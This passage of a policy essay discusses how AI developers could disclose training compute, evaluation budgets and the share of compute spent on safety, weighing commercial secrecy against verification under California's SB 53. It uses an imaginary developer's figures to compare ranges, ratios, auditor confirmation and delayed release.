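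The categories don't quite fit a safety promise either. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may be valuable safety work, but it also improves the product, so Dean and Larsen would count it as capabilities research. This makes sense for verifying a slowdown, because a company could otherwise call almost any improvement "safety". But a developer that spent heavily on such methods would appear to neglect safety. A separate category for mixed work would help, as long as readers didn't count all of it as safety work.

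The share of compute used for safety research can mislead even when it is accurate. If Halyard's total compute triples while the safety share falls from 10% to 5%, its safety researchers have 50% more compute. Halyard would quote that increase and its critics the smaller share. Both numbers are worth publishing, although neither measures the quality of the research.

Dean and Larsen suggest putting the disclosures in the safety framework that SB 53 requires, because companies can face penalties for misreporting there. The disclosures would then move to financial filings or another channel with greater liability. They expect that a chief executive who had to vouch for the figures would order careful internal checks first. This seems plausible, and it might be the scheme's quickest benefit, since some companies may not know exactly how much of their compute goes to safety.

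### Why the companies keep the figures secret

When Anthropic gave METR employee-level access in October 2026, it said it couldn't publish everything because some information could help malicious actors and some, including information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026).

A published training total could show a rival that it is using more compute than it needs. Suppose Meridian Labs, another imaginary developer, needed 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to build a model about as good as Kestrel. If Halyard published its total of 1.08 × 10<sup>26</sup>, Meridian Labs would know that roughly a third of the compute was enough. It wouldn't know how Halyard had done it, but it would have a good reason to look for the method. Customers could also use the figure to estimate what Kestrel costs to run and bargain for a lower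 price.

Companies used to accept these drawbacks. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that OpenAI published GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data in detail in 2020, and that Google published scaling laws relating compute, data and architecture to capability in 2022. It recommends that companies resume this practice so that outside experts can project where AI is heading. But the GPT-3 case also supports the companies' argument, since Meta released a model of the same size and roughly the same ability in 2022. The figure for GPT-3's total compute would have been much less useful to Meta than the recipe, which is a reason to treat the two separately.

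Some facts are both valuable to competitors and important for safety. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and developers told Reuters that this overlap leads to disputes and redactions (Channel NewsAsia, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*).

The case for secrecy is much weaker for evaluation budgets. If Halyard disclosed that it had tested Kestrel's hacking skills with 100 million tokens per attempt, a competitor would learn very little about how to build a better model. An attacker might learn that a larger budget brings better results, but the AI Security Institute has already published that. The main downside for Halyard would be embarrassment if the budget was small.

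Safety's share of compute falls somewhere in between. A full breakdown would show competitors how much Halyard was investing in its next model and how much capacity it had left for customers. Anthropic has already disclosed roughly how much of its compute serves customers and how much goes to research, training and internal use. Splitting the research part into safety and other work would reveal little more about its commercial plans, though it might start an argument about whether the company was spending enough on safety.

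### Publishing part of a figure

A developer doesn't have to choose between publishing an exact figure and publishing nothing. Halyard could disclose Kestrel's training compute in several less revealing ways:

| Disclosure | What Halyard might publish | What outsiders could check | What rivals would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Between 10<sup>26</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Whether SB 53 applies | The rough scale of the training run |
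| Ratio to the previous model | Three to five times as much | Whether new tests were probably due | How quickly Halyard is scaling up |
| Auditor's confirmation | An outsider has checked the total, including reinforcement learning, against SB 53's threshold | Whether SB 53 applies, if they trust the auditor | Very little |
| Delayed release | The exact total, a year after launch | Whether Halyard's earlier statements were true | How efficient its methods were a year ago |

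A compute range shows whether a model exceeds a legal threshold only if the threshold does not fall inside the range. For example, a range of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> includes California's threshold, so readers could not tell whether the model exceeds it. Regulators could prevent this by setting the ranges themselves, with a boundary at each threshold.

Less obviously, exact ratios can reveal secret totals. If Halyard published that Kestrel took exactly four times as much compute as its predecessor, and later released the predecessor's total of 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>, anybody could multiply the two to get Kestrel's total. Each later ratio would reveal another model's total. A company that published both ratios and old totals would therefore need to round the ratios. A range such as "three to five times" would still be precise enough for most safety purposes, but it wouldn't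 settle whether Kestrel had passed a fourfold limit. Halyard would have to ask an auditor to confirm that or, more safely, run the tests anyway.

An auditor's confirmation reveals the least to rivals and can cover almost any question, including whether Halyard left out the compute used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning. METR's finding about the growth of Anthropic's training compute was close to such a confirmation. But outsiders have to trust the auditor, and they can't use the answer to investigate anything the auditor didn't ask about. Researchers would need numbers to compare how fast several companies were scaling up.

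Delayed release would help such research the most, but it wouldn't help people judge a launch as it happens. It would still give companies a reason to be honest, since a false range or ratio would come to light a year later. It should do a developer little harm unless the developer still relies on the same methods, because the field moves quickly. Anthropic, for example, finished training three models in about four months.

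Each company could also combine these methods, depending on the figure. Companies have little reason not to publish evaluation budgets in full on the day of release, because readers need them to understand the results. For the share of compute spent on safety, an auditor could confirm that a company had spent at least the amount it promised, and the company could publish the breakdown a year later. If OpenAI had made its 2023 pledge on those terms, the first public account of what the team received would have come from an auditor instead of from unnamed sources after OpenAI disbanded the team.
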